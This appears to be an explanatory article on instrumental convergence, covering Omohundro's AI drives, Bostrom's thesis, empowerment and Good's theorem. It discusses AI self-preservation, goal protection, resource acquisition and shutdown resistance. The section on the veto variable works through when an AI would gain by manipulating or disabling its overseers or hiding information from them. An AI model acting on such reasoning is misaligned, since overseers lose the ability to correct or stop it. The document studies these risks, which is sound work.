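# Controllability, observability and persistence as instrumental goals of superintelligent AI

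## What is the claim, and where does it come from?

Instrumental convergence is the idea that capable agents with very different aims would pursue many of the same intermediate goals. Writers on AI safety have relied on it since the late 2000s because it would let people predict some of a very capable AI system's behavior without knowing its ultimate goal. If the idea is right, such a system would gather resources, keep itself well informed, and resist anyone who tried to switch it off or change its goals.

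*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) describes an agent as, roughly, a system that has goals in the outside world and beliefs about that world, and acts in whatever way it expects to serve those goals best. Its final goals are the things it values for their own sake, and its instrumental goals are the things it pursues because they help with something else. *Instrumental Convergence*, on the If Anyone Builds It website (the companion site to a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares), uses the example of drivers, one going to a funeral and another to the beach. Nearly all drivers will stop for fuel sooner or later, though none set out to buy it, so someone who knew none of their destinations could still run a profitable petrol station. The prediction holds for most drivers on most trips, but not for a driver with a full tank and two miles to go.

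In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, without implying wisdom or kindness. A superintelligence is an agent that is far better than any human at this kind of reasoning. Saying that it "wants" something describes a pattern in what it chooses and does not imply that it has feelings.

### Omohundro's chess robot

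The computer scientist Steve Omohundro set out the argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He expected sufficiently advanced AI systems "of any design" to have several "drives", which he defined as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". His stock example is a seemingly harmless robot that only plays chess.

The steps are easiest to follow in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a ten-minute talk he gave in Memphis in March 2008. He starts with a system that takes the actions most likely to accomplish its goal, and considers what happens once it can change its own software. A chess-playing robot has a strong reason to look for a better chess algorithm, because it would improve every game the robot will ever play. But a change that accidentally altered the robot's goal would spoil all those games, judged by the goal it has now. Such a system therefore has reason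 to study its own workings before editing them, and to spell out exactly what its goals are.

Omohundro then borrows from economics the idea of an agent that maximises expected utility. A utility function gives each outcome a number for how desirable it is, and the agent picks the action with the highest average utility, weighting each outcome by its probability. According to a theorem he cites, any agent that does not behave as if it were doing this can be exploited, losing resources and getting nothing it values in return. For example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will burn fuel driving in circles. Markets and natural selection select against such weaknesses only where a rival is already exploiting them. A system that inspects its own code could look for all of them in advance, and Omohundro concludes that self-improvement would make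 it more like the ideal rational agent of economic theory.

The remaining drives are easier to derive. The robot protects its utility function, because a future version that also wanted to play checkers would play less chess. It protects itself, because it can't play chess if it is switched off. It gathers space, time, matter and energy, because having more of them helps with almost any goal. A utility function that only values chess doesn't penalize hurting people in the process, and in *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) Omohundro expects the result to resemble "a paranoid human sociopath fixated on chess" unless designers build in some regard for others. The essay also describes systems that copy themselves to distant places as insurance and seek information through trade, spying or better sensors.

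Omohundro later restated the step about switching off in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016). A robot that aims to play good chess should try to stay on, because it plays no chess once it is off. He reported that his nine-year-old nephew could explain this to friends, while members of his lecture audiences had stood up red in the face to dispute it. The inference is hard to fault for a robot that cares only about chess and understands what an off switch does. Much of the later argument is about how many real systems resemble that robot.

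### Bostrom's thesis

Bostrom gave the idea its name and the wording that philosophers still quote. He paired it with the orthogonality thesis, which is that an agent of almost any intelligence could in principle have almost any final goal. A superintelligence's only final goal might be to count the grains of sand on one beach. The thesis is about what is possible, not how hard it would be to build a system with any particular goal.

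Bostrom sees several ways to predict some of a superintelligence's behavior, even though orthogonality means that its goals can't be inferred from its intelligence. If the designers are competent, the system will pursue the goal they gave it. If engineers copy a human brain into software, the copy may inherit human motives. If neither helps, an observer can still ask what would be useful to the system whatever its goal. The instrumental convergence thesis is an answer to that question. Bostrom writes that some instrumental values are convergent because attaining them "would increase the chances of the agent's goal being realized" for many final goals and in many situations. He infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them.

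He discusses five categories:

- Self-preservation. An agent whose goal extends into the future can usually do more for it by being there, even if it places no value on its own survival.
- Goal-content integrity. An agent is more likely to achieve its present final goals if its later self still has them. Bostrom thinks this more basic than survival for software, which can duplicate itself and may have little stake in any one copy.
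- Cognitive enhancement. Better reasoning tends to produce better decisions, and for similar reasons agents will tend to value many kinds of information.
- Technological perfection, by which he means more efficient ways of turning a given set of inputs into things the agent values.
- Resource acquisition. Even an agent with the modest goal of making 32 paperclips could spend further resources on checking, and rechecking, that there really are 32, so long as it had nothing better to do with them.

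Much of Bostrom's paper is about exceptions. An agent whose goals are visible to others might deliberately change them, for example by adopting promise-keeping as a final goal to become a more attractive partner. An agent with reliable expert advisers may have little use for intelligence of its own. Bostrom's example from nature is the sea squirt larva, which fixes itself to a rock and then digests part of its brain. Gathering resources may not be worth the effort when technology is poor, or when competitors already hold everything within reach. Bostrom also gives Omohundro's appeal to rationality less weight. An agent that expects to meet no clever bookmaker loses little by holding some incoherent beliefs, so it has no general reason to correct them all. This point is minor in the paper, but it weakens Omohundro's inference that all self-improving systems will arrive at the same rational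 design.

He also disliked the word "drive", because it suggests a psychological urge. Filing a tax return is a fairly convergent instrumental goal for people in modern societies, but nobody would say that humans have a drive to file taxes. They file because not filing would get in the way of their other goals.

Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment (the problem of giving AI systems the goals that people intend), adds the condition that a strategy must beat its alternatives for most goals, not just beat doing nothing. A $20,000 plane ticket would get a traveller to San Francisco, but travellers will not converge on buying one because a $400 ticket gets them there too. Acquiring resources is a general enough strategy that it plausibly meets the condition, while acquiring them by mining with pickaxes probably does not.

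Tarsney says the argument for catastrophic risk needs two more premises. The first is that developers will find it hard to be confident, before they first deploy an agent, that training has removed any default tendency to seek power. Orthogonality supports this premise, because intelligence alone would not give an agent an aversion to power. The second is that an agent that has superhuman abilities and values power would be a grave danger to people. Tarsney aims to defend only part of the convergence premise, and says he is unsure how much weight the whole argument deserves.

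### Controllability, observability and persistence

Controllability and observability are terms from control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with steering systems such as aircraft and chemical plants. Roughly, a system is controllable if its operators can use its inputs to bring it to any state they choose, and observable if they can work out its state from its outputs (both terms have exact mathematical definitions). When the terms are applied to a superintelligent AI, the AI is the operator and the world is the system it steers. Controllability then means how far the AI can steer its surroundings and its own operating conditions, that is, its power supply, computing hardware, permissions and inputs, and the people who can change or stop it. Observability means how far it can tell what is going on around it. The third term, persistence, is an ordinary word that here covers both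 the AI's continued operation and the continuation of its present goals.

These goals regroup the standard list and add nothing to it.

| Goal | Bostrom's categories | Omohundro's drives |
|---|---|---|
| Controllability | Resource acquisition; technological perfection | Acquiring resources; using them efficiently |
| Observability | Cognitive enhancement, including information | Acquiring information; modelling itself |
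| Persistence | Self-preservation; goal-content integrity | Self-protection; protecting the utility function |

The list is sorted this way because an agent needs observability, controllability and persistence to keep a control loop running. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and they argue that it requires a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. Their definition is broad enough to include people, institutions and machines. The loop fails at sensing if the agent has poor sensors, and at intervening if it has no means to act. An agent that no longer exists cannot set goals, which Chin and colleagues count as a complete loss of control.

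The proposed goals don't fit perfectly into these three categories. Cognitive enhancement doesn't quite belong under observability, because it improves an agent's decisions as well as its sensing. Resources also serve persistence, since an agent can use them for backups and defences. Many authors prefer to group the goals under power. Tarsney notes that many if not all of them are ways of gaining or keeping power, although formal definitions of power differ. Separating the goals is useful in practice because a system might show one without the others. For example, a program could constantly seek information but do nothing to stay running.

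### Whose control?

Most writing on AI and control is about people's control over the machine, whereas the convergence argument is about control by the machine. Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, asks how humanity can remain safely in control while benefiting from a superior intelligence, and argues that nobody can fully control advanced AI. He quotes an engineer, Chong, who traces the problem to a "lack of controllability of machines". Observability can likewise mean either people's view into an AI system or the system's view of the world.

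The worry is that the more control an AI has, the less people have. If the chess robot disables its off switch, it gains control over its own operating conditions, and the person who could have shut it down loses control over the robot. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016) reports the general form of the argument, that capable systems acting autonomously will often be subject to effects that make meaningful human control harder to maintain. It uses the word "corrigible" for systems that do not behave in these ways. A corrigible system lets people correct it or shut it down. An AI can also weaken human control by limiting what people know. Arbital says to expect, by default, that an AI would try to keep its programmers from learning facts that would lead them to modify its goals.

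Still, one side's gain in control need not equal the other's loss. Chin and colleagues separate losing control of an AI from losing control of the things people care about, such as a reliable food supply. People could lose control of those things through disruption alone, without any AI gaining control of anything. It also seems possible for an AI to gain control without people losing it. An AI that runs an electricity grid has a great deal of control over the grid, but the grid's owners may be better placed to get what they want, provided they can still redirect or replace the AI. The convergence argument applies most strongly to that condition, because a system that seeks to persist would have reason to take away their ability to redirect or replace it.

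### Three claims under one name

People use "instrumental convergence" for claims of different strengths. The weakest is that control, information and continued existence would help with most final goals. A stronger claim is that capable agents will therefore pursue these things. The strongest is that AI systems will do so no matter how developers build, train and deploy them.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates the first two claims. Bostrom's sentence contains both, joined by the word "implying", and Thorstad finds that several later authors state only the usefulness claim and then assume or argue that pursuit follows. He thinks pursuit is much harder to establish, because agents have many goals and will not sacrifice all the others to one. Money would help him with many of his aims, he says, but it does not follow that he would rob a bank if he could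 get away with it, since he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. He adds that pursuit comes in degrees. Most people pursue some money, few would do others serious harm for it, and hardly anyone seeks permanent control over humanity. An argument for catastrophe depends on agents pursuing power to that last degree, so evidence that agents commonly want a little power is not enough.

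The usefulness claim is about "most" goals, but there are endlessly many possible goals, so "most" means nothing until someone specifies how to count them. Arbital uses a hypothetical list of short computer programs, each encoding a goal that an agent could feasibly optimise for. It calls a type of strategy convergent if that strategy looks like the best available for at least 90 per cent of them, and describes the threshold as arbitrary. Tarsney imagines drawing an agent's goals at random and asks whether the agent would more likely than not pursue a given thing. Neither method establishes which goals developers will put into real systems. Careful versions of the claim also allow exceptions, which recent summaries sometimes omit. *The Veto Variable* (2026) presents it as a result that sufficiently capable goal-directed agents converge on the same sub-goals "whatever their terminal goal",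 and then cites the philosopher Gallow's objection that randomly chosen desires produce only biases towards certain choices, not guarantees.

The claim that a system's architecture does not matter goes back to Omohundro's phrase "of any design". In the Memphis talk he said he did not care whether a system used neural networks, theorem provers or genetic algorithms, because all of them were subject to the same pressures. He thought almost any sufficiently powerful system would converge on one architecture by learning and improving itself, so its starting design would stop mattering. The claim therefore depends heavily on self-improvement, and that premise is disputed. Lawfare's *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* argues that the incentives are more complicated than the classic accounts assume.

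Some readers have taken the claim without that condition. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a blog post from a project at Utrecht University, takes Omohundro to be describing "AIs of the kind we already have", and objects. The objection has force against that reading. An ordinary chess program searches only through positions on a board, so it doesn't consider the possibility of being unplugged and won't act to prevent it, even though a more capable AI with the same goal might.

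Today's systems raise a different difficulty. According to *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), convergence scenarios tend to assume an agent with one overriding goal that determines all its others. Humans, by contrast, have conflicting aims and compromise between them. Large language models are trained on enormous quantities of human writing and take most of their values from texts that express a great variety of goals, so on this view they have no single overriding goal either. They could still have instrumental goals, since an agent with fifty aims may need electricity for all of them, but it is harder to say how far such an agent would go to get it.

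A system could also acquire these goals through training, without reasoning its way to them. On Arbital's account, the straightforward route requires a system to understand that it is a program and that it achieves more with more computing power. But if programmers keep adding hardware and the system's results improve each time, training could reinforce whatever behaviour accompanied the additions. The system might then come to seek hardware without ever working out why it is useful.

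## Would more control and a clearer view help with any goal?

The claim that control and information help with most final goals is partly mathematical, and most of the mathematics predates the debate about AI.

### Two tests from control theory

Control theorists usually start with a linear system that changes in steps:

x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t)

y(t) = Cx(t)

The state x is a list of n numbers that completely describes the system, u is the input the operator chooses, and y is the sensor reading. The matrix A determines how the state changes on its own, B determines how inputs change it, and C determines which parts of it the sensors measure.

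The system is controllable if, for any two states, some sequence of inputs takes it from the first to the second. A single input can move the state only in the directions in B. At the next step, A acts on the effect of that input, which adds the directions in AB, and the step after that adds those in A²B. No new directions appear after n steps, so the test is whether the matrix [B, AB, …, Aⁿ⁻¹B] has rank n, meaning that n of its columns are linearly independent.

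The system is observable if an operator who knows the inputs can work out the starting state x from the readings. The first reading gives Cx. The second, minus the effect of the known input, gives CAx, and so on. The operator can solve for x only if the matrix formed by stacking C, CA, …, CAⁿ⁻¹ has rank n.

A cart on a track has a position and a velocity. At each step the position grows by the velocity and the velocity stays the same, so A = [[1, 1], [0, 1]]. If the operator can change the velocity, B is the column (0, 1) and AB is (1, 1). These are independent, so the rank is 2 and the cart is controllable. For example, the operator can move it from rest at 0 to rest at 5 by pushing by +5 and then by −5. If the operator can only shift the position, B and AB are both (1, 0), so the rank is 1 and no sequence of shifts can change the velocity.

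With a position sensor, C is the row (1, 0) and CA is (1, 1), so the cart is observable. The operator can get the velocity by taking the difference between two successive positions. If the only sensor measures velocity, C and CA are both (0, 1). The rank is then 1, and the operator cannot work out where the cart started, however many readings they take.

Both tests give a yes-or-no answer. They ignore noise and motor strength, so a cart with a weak motor passes as easily as one with a powerful one. Neither test refers to a goal. To ask whether more control would help, we need a measure that comes in degrees.

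### Measuring control in bits

Empowerment is such a measure. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced it in 2005, and Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, describe it as a combined measure of controllability and observability. It is the largest possible mutual information between an agent's actions and its later sensor readings:

E = max over p(a) of I(S; A), where I(S; A) = H(S) − H(S|A)

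H(S) is the uncertainty, in bits, about the later reading S, and H(S|A) is the uncertainty that remains once the action A is known. Their difference is the part of the uncertainty that the action accounts for. The maximum runs over every way the agent might choose its actions, so empowerment measures what the agent could do, regardless of what it actually does.

In a world without chance, each action leads to exactly one reading, so H(S|A) is zero and empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different readings the agent can bring about. For example, suppose an agent on a grid can step north, south, east or west, or stay put, and senses which square it is on. In the open, its five actions lead to five different squares, so its empowerment is log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits. In a corner, walls block two of the moves and leave the agent where it was, so it can reach only three different squares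 and its empowerment is log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. A blind agent gets the same reading whatever it does, so its empowerment is 0 however much it can move.

Empowerment measured over several steps is highest in places with many exits. In a 10 × 10 maze that Salge and colleagues reproduce, five-step empowerment ranges from 3.46 bits, where an agent can reach 11 squares, to 5.52 bits, where it can reach 46.

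Control and observation depend on each other in this measure. In another of the grid worlds that Salge and colleagues review, a box stands in the middle. If the agent can push the box but not sense it, empowerment is the same everywhere, as if there were no box. If the agent can also sense the box, empowerment rises nearby, although the agent's actions have the same physical effects. If the box is fixed in place, sensing it makes no difference to empowerment.

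Knowing the present situation can also give an agent control. Suppose one of two buttons lights a lamp, and the agent doesn't know which. Given what it knows, each button has a 50% chance of lighting the lamp, so its empowerment over the lamp is zero. Once it knows which button works, its empowerment is one bit.

Empowerment understates the value of a clear view because it leaves out information about things the agent can't affect. A rain sensor adds nothing to the empowerment of an agent that can't change the weather, though it would help the agent decide whether to carry an umbrella. Some of the theorems on power-seeking formalise having options differently, treating power as a set of available lotteries over outcomes.

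For linear systems, empowerment is directly linked to the rank tests. *Control Capacity of Partially Observable Dynamic Systems in Continuous Time* (Tiomkin, Polani and Tishby, 2017) computes empowerment for a noisy, continuous-time version of the equations above, with a cap on the total energy of the inputs. The solution uses the controllability Gramian, a matrix that records how strongly inputs can move the state in each direction and has full rank exactly when the system is controllable. In the paper's example, empowerment stopped growing as the control signal got longer, because the effect of old inputs on the system gradually fades.

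Stronger inputs bring diminishing returns too. *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems* (Tiomkin, Nemenman and colleagues, 2023) gives a formula in which each independent direction contributes ½ log₂(1 + ρσ) bits, where ρ is the system's responsiveness in that direction and σ is the power the agent uses there. Once ρσ is large, doubling the power adds only about half a bit. Bits don't measure utility, however, so that half bit could still be decisive for some goals.

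### Agents built to seek control

Researchers have built simulated agents whose only objective is to maximise empowerment. These agents show what an agent does when it seeks only control, but they can't show that control arises as an instrumental goal, because their designers made it the final goal.

A hanging pendulum barely responds to a weak motor, whereas small pushes can make an upright one fall in many different ways. The upright position therefore has higher empowerment, and the controller that Tiomkin and colleagues built finds and holds that position without any reward for doing so.

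In *A Unified Framework for Empowerment and Predictive Control*, Chung, Shah and colleagues (2026) dropped a simulated one-legged hopper on the ground. Their empowerment controller got it up again and settled it in a crouch, which was more controllable than standing straight.

The second experiment bears more directly on the instrumental question because it adds a separate task, which was to swing a pendulum up and keep it within about six degrees of vertical. The controller got credit only while the pendulum was in that range, so it had nothing to guide it at the start, when the pendulum hung straight down. With the task alone, it failed on every system. With one of the four planning methods, empowerment alone kept a pendulum on a moving cart upright 76 per cent of the time, and empowerment combined with the task did so 99 per cent of the time. On a double pendulum, empowerment alone managed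 3 per cent at best, while the combination reached 86 per cent with one planning method and 0 with two others. The combination never did worse than empowerment alone.

This is decent evidence that seeking control can help with a goal the agent can't yet see how to reach. But as Chung and colleagues point out, the upright position that the task asks for is also where the agent has the most control. If the task had been to let the pendulum hang still, seeking empowerment would have worked against it. Salge and colleagues warn more generally that an agent that maximises empowerment will not seek out a goal state that has little of it. Looking further ahead doesn't reliably help either, since Chung and colleagues found that longer planning horizons sometimes made performance worse.

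When several such agents share a world, one agent's control can reduce another's. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (Shah, Polani and colleagues, 2026) describes two motorised pendulums with their tips joined by an elastic tendon. Each maximised its empowerment, measured as control over its own angle. When one motor was much stronger, that pendulum tended to swing upright and hold the weaker one down through the tendon. When the motors were about equally strong, both pendulums could stand up at once, though each then generally had less empowerment than a dominant pendulum. If one pendulum maximised its partner's empowerment instead of its own, the partner could stand up even with a motor too weak to lift it alone.

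They also simulated a flock of 125 agents. Under ordinary flocking rules, each agent turns towards its neighbours' heading, so the flock lines up and its members lose individual control over their direction. Empowerment-maximising agents resisted this and split into two streams moving in opposite directions. In another run with 100 agents, one was chosen as leader and the other 99 worked to empower it. The 99 lined up with each other, and the leader moved against them.

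None of these agents had any attitude to the others, whose actions Shah and colleagues modelled as interference. The weaker pendulum ended up standing or pinned depending on the relative strength of the motors and on whose empowerment the stronger pendulum was maximising. A pendulum is a very simple stand-in for an AI system, but this is a clear case of control-seeking harming another agent without hostility.

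### Why free information never hurts an ideal agent

Whatever its goal, an agent that maximises expected utility never expects to do worse by looking at free information before it decides. Philosophers usually call this Good's theorem, after the statistician I. J. Good, who published a short proof in 1967.

Suppose the agent must choose an action a without knowing the state of the world s. If it decides now, its expected utility is

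max over a of Σ P(s) U(a, s)

If it first learns some piece of evidence e, it can choose a different action for each possible e, and its expected utility is

Σ P(e) [max over a of Σ P(s|e) U(a, s)]

In the second case, the agent could ignore the evidence and do what it would have done anyway. Averaged over all the evidence it might see, that plan has the same expected utility as deciding now. The best plan can't be worse than this one, so looking first is at least as good as deciding now.

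Suppose a delivery robot can cross a bridge or take the long road. The bridge is open with probability 0.6. Crossing has a utility of 10 if the bridge is open and 0 if it is closed, and the long road has a utility of 7 either way. Without information, crossing has an expected utility of 6, so the robot takes the long road and gets 7. If it can check the bridge first, it crosses when the bridge is open and takes the long road otherwise, for an expected utility of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 7 = 8.8, which is 1.8 more than without the check.

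A less reliable report is worth less. Suppose the traffic report is right only 80 per cent of the time. After a report of "open", the probability that the bridge is open rises to 0.86, and crossing is worthwhile. The robot's overall expected utility is 7.88. If the report is right only 60 per cent of the time, a report of "open" raises the probability only to 0.69. Crossing is then worth 6.9, which is less than the long road, so the robot takes the long road whatever it hears and the report is worth nothing.

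The same reasoning applies to control. If an agent gives up nothing to get an extra option, the option can't lower the expected utility of its best choice, because the agent can leave it unused. If the delivery robot gains access to a ferry worth 6, it still takes the long road and gets 7. If the ferry is worth 8, the robot takes it and gains 1.

These results hold for every utility function, which is the closest the argument comes to covering "any goal". But they establish only that free information and free options are never worse than going without them. They give the agent a reason to seek information only if the information might change a decision, and a reason to seek control only if the new option might be better than the old ones. An agent that expects neither is indifferent, so the results give it no reason to seek information or control.

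The theorem also assumes an agent that has a definite probability for everything relevant, updates those probabilities correctly, and maximises expected utility both now and later. Graves relaxed one of these conditions in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* by extending Good's result to agents that learn from evidence they are not certain of. Other conditions are harder to relax. According to *Can free evidence be bad?*, the theorem fails under plausible decision rules for agents with imprecise beliefs or desires, such as an agent that can't narrow the chance of rain down further than 30 to 60 per cent. Philosophers have raised similar doubts about agents that are rational by some standard other than expected utility. So the theorem is secure for the idealised agents in Omohundro's argument, but much less so for an AI system whose beliefs and preferences are not fully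 coherent.

### Making the world easier to predict

An agent can get a clearer view of the world by adding sensors or by changing the world so that there is less to observe. Sotala (2016), in *Simplifying the environment*, proposes that an agent would tend to make its surroundings simpler and more predictable in a way that suits its aims, and that this is a further convergent instrumental goal. The more interacting parts an environment has, the more computation the agent needs to predict what will happen, so simplifying the environment lets it plan just as well with less computation.

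People routinely make their surroundings easier to predict and control. They build houses that keep the indoor temperature steady, and programmers hide messy details under layers of abstraction. Sotala draws on a 1995 paper by Hammond, Converse and Grass, who listed ways in which agents stabilise their surroundings. People return drinking glasses to the same shelf so that nobody has to search for them, and eat dinner at the same hour so that nobody has to plan around it. A traveller who always books the latest flight in and the latest flight out can use the same plan for any conference without knowing the programme.

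A commenter on Sotala's post thought the whole proposal was just a general drive for efficiency, and that plain risk aversion could explain some of the examples, such as buying insurance. Sotala agreed that these were good points. He had already suggested that simplification might be part of cognitive enhancement or resource acquisition. He also had no citable source for his first example, that the Go program AlphaGo gave up expected points to keep its games simple. The objection seems right about how to classify simplification, but it doesn't affect the prediction, because an agent with limited computing power would still have a reason to simplify.

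But predictability can conflict with control. An agent rewarded only for predictability might leave the pendulum hanging, for example. Salge and colleagues note that methods that reward an agent for being able to predict its future tend to leave it in stable, monotonous surroundings unless their designers add something to prevent this.

People are among the least predictable parts of an environment, so simplifying it can mean limiting what they do. Mild versions of this are familiar, such as forms with a fixed set of answers or a warehouse that keeps pedestrians out of the robots' lanes. A more capable system could make people more predictable by steering their habits, narrowing their choices, or keeping them away from whatever it relied on. It wouldn't need to be hostile, and some people might find the result convenient, but they would still have fewer choices. The system could also more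 easily foresee what they would do, including whether they would try to stop it.

It isn't obvious that simplifying the world would favour violence. Sotala points out that destruction can make the world harder to understand, because it replaces patterns that human researchers have already studied with conditions that nobody has studied. As an exception to the preference for simplicity, he notes that losing Go players sometimes complicate the position on purpose, hoping that the opponent will slip. An agent that handled complexity better than its rivals would likewise have a reason to preserve or increase it. Encryption combines simplicity and complexity, since the data stay orderly for whoever holds the key but look random to everyone else.

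### Goals that gain nothing

Some goals depend only on what the agent already controls. Suppose the cart's goal is to stand still, and it can measure and change its velocity but can't tell where it is. It fails the observability test, but it can still achieve its goal completely by cancelling its velocity in one step. A position sensor would make it fully observable but wouldn't help it stand still. More generally, an agent needs control over the parts of the world its goal depends on, plus whatever it must use to reach them. It will usually lack some of that control if its goal concerns a large part of the world or the distant future, but it may already have enough if its goal concerns only one room.

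At the other extreme, an agent can reach a point where it has no more control to gain. If the agent in the 10 × 10 maze plans far enough ahead, it can reach every square from any other, so its empowerment is the same everywhere. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", in which all-powerful agents see no difference between one position and another. No real system has nearly this much control over the whole world, though one might have it over everything its goal involves.

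An agent also has to give something up to gain control or information. The delivery robot should give up as much as 1.8 to check the bridge, but not 2. In *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too*, Wheeler describes the orthodox view that apparent exceptions to Good's theorem all involve a hidden sacrifice made to learn, which the agent can weigh against the quality of its choice. Thinking also uses resources. The grid agent has 3,125 possible sequences of five actions and nearly ten million of ten, so fully mapping its options soon takes a lot of computation.

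The minimum energy that physics requires for gaining control and information is very low. Takahashi and Hayashi (2026), in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, propose measuring how many bits of control and of learned structure an agent gets per joule. For an agent that keeps reusing its memory, thermodynamics allows at most about 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits of learning per joule at room temperature, far more than any existing hardware achieves. The equipment, time and lost opportunities involved matter more in practice. These tend to decrease as technology improves, so a more capable agent would find more control and information worth having.

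An agent that can already satisfy its goal has no use for more control or a clearer view. A heating system that aims to keep a room above 18 degrees gains nothing from a second boiler if the first is enough. The usual reply is that an agent can never be completely certain of success, as with Bostrom's paperclip counter that keeps rechecking its 32 paperclips. That reply is correct for an agent that maximises the probability of success, but the remaining gains can be tiny. If more sensors would raise the probability from 0.999 to 0.9999, the improvement is worth less than a thousandth of the value of the goal, and the agent is worse off if it gives up more than it gains. An agent that stops at "good enough" wouldn't consider adding the sensors.

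The last exception is strategic. Good's theorem assumes that looking doesn't change the payoff of each action, which can be false when other agents are watching. Suppose an agent owns a sealed box that is equally likely to hold 100 coins or none. The agent can use only 80 of the coins, so the box is worth 40 to it on average. A buyer could use all of them, and offers 45. If neither has looked inside, they trade, and the agent is 5 better off on average. Now suppose the buyer knows that the agent has looked. An agent that had seen 100 coins wouldn't sell for 45, so an agent willing to sell must have an empty box, and the buyer won't trade. Raising the offer to 80 or more doesn't help, because owners of empty boxes would accept it too, and the average box holds only 50 coins. The agent keeps a box worth 40 to it on average, so looking has left it 5 worse off.

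If the agent could look without the buyer's knowledge, it would sell the box when empty, keep it when full, and get 62.5 on average. So the information is valuable, and the harm comes from the buyer knowing the agent has it. An agent in this position has a reason either to avoid looking and let others see that it hasn't, or to look in secret.

Control can backfire in the same way. Banks fit time locks to their safes because a manager who can't open the safe is of little use to a robber. An AI system may face a similar problem with the people who run it. If they treat a request for wider permissions as a warning sign and restrict the system, the request would reduce its control.

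## Would any goal give a system reason to keep running and keep its goals?

An agent that has no use for more control or information may still need to stay on. A heating system might gain nothing from a second boiler, but it can't heat the room while it is off. It also has to keep its goal, because it may let the room go cold if someone reprograms it to save electricity. Survival and goal preservation usually go together, but a system can run for years after its goals have changed, and a copy or successor can keep pursuing the original goal after the system is gone.

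### Fetching the coffee

The computer scientist Stuart Russell sums up the argument for survival as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Like the chess robot, a robot whose only goal is to bring someone coffee has a reason to stay on even if it places no value on its own existence. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) use the line in *The Off-Switch Game* to answer the argument that an AI would have no reason to resist shutdown unless someone programmed it to preserve itself.

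*The Veto Variable* turns this into a general argument. It considers any goal that needs the agent to operate for some length of time with the goal unchanged throughout. People can stop the agent or rewrite its goal at any point. Let X* be how much of the goal the agent expects to achieve if nobody ever intervenes, v the probability that somebody does, and L the expected loss if that happens. The agent then expects to achieve

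X* − vL

If X* is 100, v is 0.1 and L is 80, the agent expects 92. It would expect 100 if people had the same ability to stop it but never used it. The same calculation applies to making coffee, playing chess or anything else that takes time, so the argument doesn't have to count possible goals or say what "most" of them have in common. But the conclusion is nearly built into the premises, as the paper concedes, because an agent that has to keep running to achieve its goal will obviously do worse if it stops. How much the argument shows therefore depends on which goals and agents fit the premises.

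One premise is that the agent sees no corrective value in being stopped. Suppose the chess robot is certain it wants to play chess but knows its memory sometimes gets corrupted. If a technician switches it off and repairs it, it will play more good games in the long run. For this robot L is negative, and it has a reason to preserve the technician's access.

Even an agent that does fit the premises may do best to accept the risk of being stopped. *The Veto Variable* compares compliance with three alternatives, which are becoming indispensable, influencing the people in charge, and removing their ability to intervene. The gain from an alternative, relative to complying, is

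R = qΔ − c − p(d′ − d)

Here q is the probability that the attempt works, Δ is how much of the expected loss it recovers, and c is the loss from making the attempt. The original expected loss d is vL, which is 8 in the example. The attempt also has a probability p of provoking an intervention that would not otherwise have happened, with a loss of d′. Suppose a campaign of influence has an even chance of recovering half of d, involves a loss of 1 to carry out, and has a 5 per cent chance of provoking a shutdown with a loss of 90. Then R = 0.5 × 4 − 1 − 0.05 × 82 = −3.1, so the agent should comply. If the chance of provoking a shutdown drops to 1 per cent, R rises to 0.18 and the campaign is just worth trying.

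If an agent removes people to stop them from intervening, it also loses the electricity, hardware and maintenance they supply. If those are worth more than 8 to the agent, it ends up worse off even if it succeeds. It loses much less by locking out a few operators, because most of the supplies come from other people. By these calculations, compliance looks sensible for a system that depends on people and is rarely interrupted by them, but less sensible for one that can act without detection or run its own power plants.

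A benevolent goal doesn't remove the incentive. If an AI's goal is human welfare, killing everyone would defeat it. But overseers may stop the AI for reasons unrelated to welfare, such as legal liability or political pressure, and the AI would expect to do more good if they stopped it less often. It could achieve this honestly, by performing well in full view, or it could distort what its overseers know. *The Veto Variable* argues that a goal of maximizing total welfare may do little to discourage distortion, because there are so few overseers. If a thousand people oversee a system that serves eight billion, and everyone's welfare counts equally, the total would fall by only one part in eight million even if those thousand people lost all their welfare. The argument fails if the goal forbids manipulation outright or counts living under a system that nobody can overrule as a harm to everyone.

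### When being switched off costs nothing

Some goals can be completed before a shutdown. A robot that has to bring one cup of coffee by 9 a.m. loses nothing if someone switches it off at 5 p.m. It might still have reason to use the extra hours to check that the coffee arrived, like Bostrom's paperclip counter, but only if it is trying to make success as certain as possible. A standing goal, such as keeping an office supplied with coffee, has no end point.

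Other goals can be achieved without this particular agent. A robot that has set the timer on a coffee machine can be off when the coffee brews. If a newer model would fetch the coffee faster, the old robot serves its goal best by letting the newer model replace it. This removes the reason to survive only if the replacement has the same goal. If the new model would make tea instead, the old robot has as much reason to prevent the replacement as to prevent a shutdown.

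An AI whose only final goal is to be shut down is a clear counterexample to the claim that every goal gives an agent a reason to survive, because it has no reason to stay on for its own sake. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein and Robinson, 2024) proposes building such AIs. One that acquired a dangerous ability might reveal it by using it to get itself switched off, which the paper describes as a trip wire. The AI might also manipulate people into shutting it down, perhaps by threatening to do damage if they didn't, but the paper argues that the proposal can overcome this problem.

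### The off-switch game

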